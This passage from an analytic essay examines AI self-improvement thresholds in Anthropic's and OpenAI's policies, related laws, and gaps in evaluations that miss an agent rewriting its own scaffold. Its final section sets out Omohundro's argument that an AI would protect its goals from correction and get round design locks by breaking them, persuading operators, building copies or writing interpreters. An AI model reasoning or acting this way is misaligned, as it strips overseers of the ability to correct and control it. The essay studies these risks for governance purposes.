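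"Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing and efficiency each normally increase threefold a year, or ninefold altogether, so doubling the rate would mean 81-fold progress in a year. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily achieve this. The first wording, in February 2026, could be read as meaning only doubled productivity, but Anthropic ruled out that reading in April.

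METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before is close to this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the threshold allows for expected progress.

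A threshold based on speed may give a late warning. In an earlier filing, Anthropic told investors that it had been slow to notice large increases in its research speed and that this could happen again, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). Judging individual models is also difficult. In February, Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it wanted.

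### What happens after the threshold

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company must get an outside review of its risk report if the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. It also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models.

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. Any developer past the threshold should be able to argue strongly that:

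- users and thieves, including those with a powerful state behind them, won't become much more able to cause a catastrophe;
- the same is true of insiders with the most access, including the chief executive;
- its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, for instance because of dangerous goals acquired in training.

Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these standards if its competitors don't. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the stricter first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Under the current version, Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

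OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also uses speed as a measure. Its highest level for AI self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. Neither company's threshold depends on which parts of a system are fixed, so a system with frozen weights could cross either one.

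### Laws and voluntary agreements

GovAI notes that company policies like these were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But the main numerical thresholds in these laws measure the size of a model's training run, not how much of a company's research the model does. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, applies to developers of models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

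The laws also touch on recursive self-improvement in two other passages, though neither limits it. SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, which is where automated AI research takes place. The introductory text of the EU Act mentions models that train other models as a possible source of systemic risk.

According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), federal AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

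### Checks that miss changes to the scaffold

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that company policies call for the right tests but at the wrong times. Companies already test their models with good scaffolds, but they usually test again in response to something that happens in training, such as the end of a post-training run at Google DeepMind. If an agent rewrites its scaffold after that, it may become much more capable without any retraining, so nothing would prompt a new assessment.

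They describe Anthropic's triggers as a fourfold increase in effective computing or six months of accumulated improvements from post-training. The timing rules in version 3.4 are different. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis in two cases:

- It releases a model that is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
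- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

These rules don't depend on retraining, but they still apply model by model. An agent that rewrote its scaffold once an hour could go through more than 2,000 versions in three months, all with the same model. A version would get a separate analysis only if somebody noticed that the risk had increased and treated a familiar model in a new scaffold as a new case.

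OpenAI's policy comes closer to closing the gap. It covers any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including agents OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI still has to decide which systems qualify, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that this differs from checking whether a particular agent is extending its own abilities. OpenAI also accepts that a single round of tests gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may later do.

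The same gap exists in testing software. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, lets an agent write and run its own diagnostic programs during a task. It records the agent's starting scaffold but keeps no standard record of whether the agent's reachable set grew during the task.

An auditor needs to ask both whether a system's weights are frozen and whether it can build itself new tools. Asking only about the weights would catch a system like SEAL, which changes its weights, but miss an agent that builds itself new tools while its weights stay frozen.

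All this assumes that a new scaffold can extend what a frozen model can do. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose testing this by putting one frozen model in four increasingly capable scaffolds, but they have not run the test. They would count the tasks that the model solves at least once in many attempts, as a rough substitute for the reachable set. They predict that only the fourth scaffold, which lets the agent write and keep tools, could allow the count to level off and then rise again in the same run. If the count were the same for all four, an audit of the model alone would miss nothing, at least for those scaffolds.

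Later results give the assumption some support. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, rewriting the scaffold raised scores so much that a safety assessment using the original scaffold would have badly underestimated the models' abilities. But on Terminal-Bench, rewriting a shared scaffold made little difference. An auditor who retested after every edit would therefore raise many false alarms, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept. It might be enough to log every edit and retest when an agent acquires a new kind of tool.

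### What a fixed design costs

Keeping a design fixed also prevents repairs. In late 2026, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the delay let the company move staff to security work, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay was useful because Anthropic postponed pre-training while still changing those systems. A rule that froze the systems too would have left the issues unfixed.

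A good rule would therefore allow repairs and restrict gains in capability. Amodei's waiting period tries to do this, since it applies only to using a new model to make later frontier models more capable. But some work, such as developing a better method of finding errors in training code, makes the next model both safer and more capable, so a company under commercial pressure could describe much ordinary research as repair.

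Competitors may also leave their own designs changeable. Anthropic gives this as its reason for dropping its promise to pause regardless of what others do. It argues that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would determine how fast the field moves, and those who stopped would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Amodei also rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

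This is a serious argument, but every developer can use it, including the careless ones. If they all do, nobody slows down, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. The argument also gets stronger as progress gets faster, because a delay of a given length then sets a developer further back. Both points are reasons for rules that bind all the leading developers at once. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called on AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors.

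Fixing a capable system's design also doesn't stop it from designing a different system, and language models with frozen weights already help to do this. To prevent it, a company has to control what its models may work on, who approves a training run and who gets the chips. IT之家 reports that Anthropic is considering a policy change that would keep people in control of frontier model development. Anthropic also says it doesn't intend to let Claude design such models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes possible.

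### Omohundro's argument

These restrictions assume that the pressure to change a design comes from people. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI system could have its own reasons to get round them:

1. The system has a goal and chooses the actions that it expects to achieve the goal best.
2. Some changes to its software or hardware would make it better at achieving that goal from then on.
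3. Since the benefits last, the system has a reason to make such changes, almost whatever its goal is.
4. Changing the goal is different. If the system came to want something else, it would stop working towards what it wants now. It therefore has a reason to protect its goal while it improves everything else.

A system whose goal is to prove theorems would adopt a faster method of searching for proofs, but it would resist a change that made painting its goal instead. A Gödel machine behaves similarly because it evaluates any new utility function using its current one. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions, such as a system that gains an advantage over others by changing its goals.

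He doubted that locking the design would work, because a system like this would treat the lock as another problem to solve and might break it or persuade an operator to remove it. Giving the system an aversion to changing its own code might not help either. It could still build an improved copy, hand difficult work to outside programs, or write an interpreter on top of its fixed code and then reprogram that. The interpreter would work like Turing's universal machine.

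If Omohundro is right, the fourth step also makes repair harder, because a system with a faulty goal would have the same reason to protect it as a system with a good one.

The main objection is that a system can be very capable without having goals of this kind. Drexler argues that AI services can do bounded tasks, such as translating a document, without trying to bring about any particular long-term future. An agent with an hour to finish a job gains nothing from an improvement that takes a day to install. This objection greatly narrows the range of systems the argument applies to, but doesn't refute it. How much safety this gives us depends on what developers build, and they are building agents for longer and longer tasks, in which an early improvement has more time to be useful.

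Another objection is that the third and fourth steps can conflict. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI would face the same difficulty as its makers. If it couldn't be sure that a more capable version would share its goals, creating one might defeat those goals. The argument is most convincing when improvement means training a new model, since nobody yet has a reliable way to give a model exactly the goals they want. It is much less convincing for a faster memory or a new tool in the scaffold, which an agent could add with little risk to its goals.
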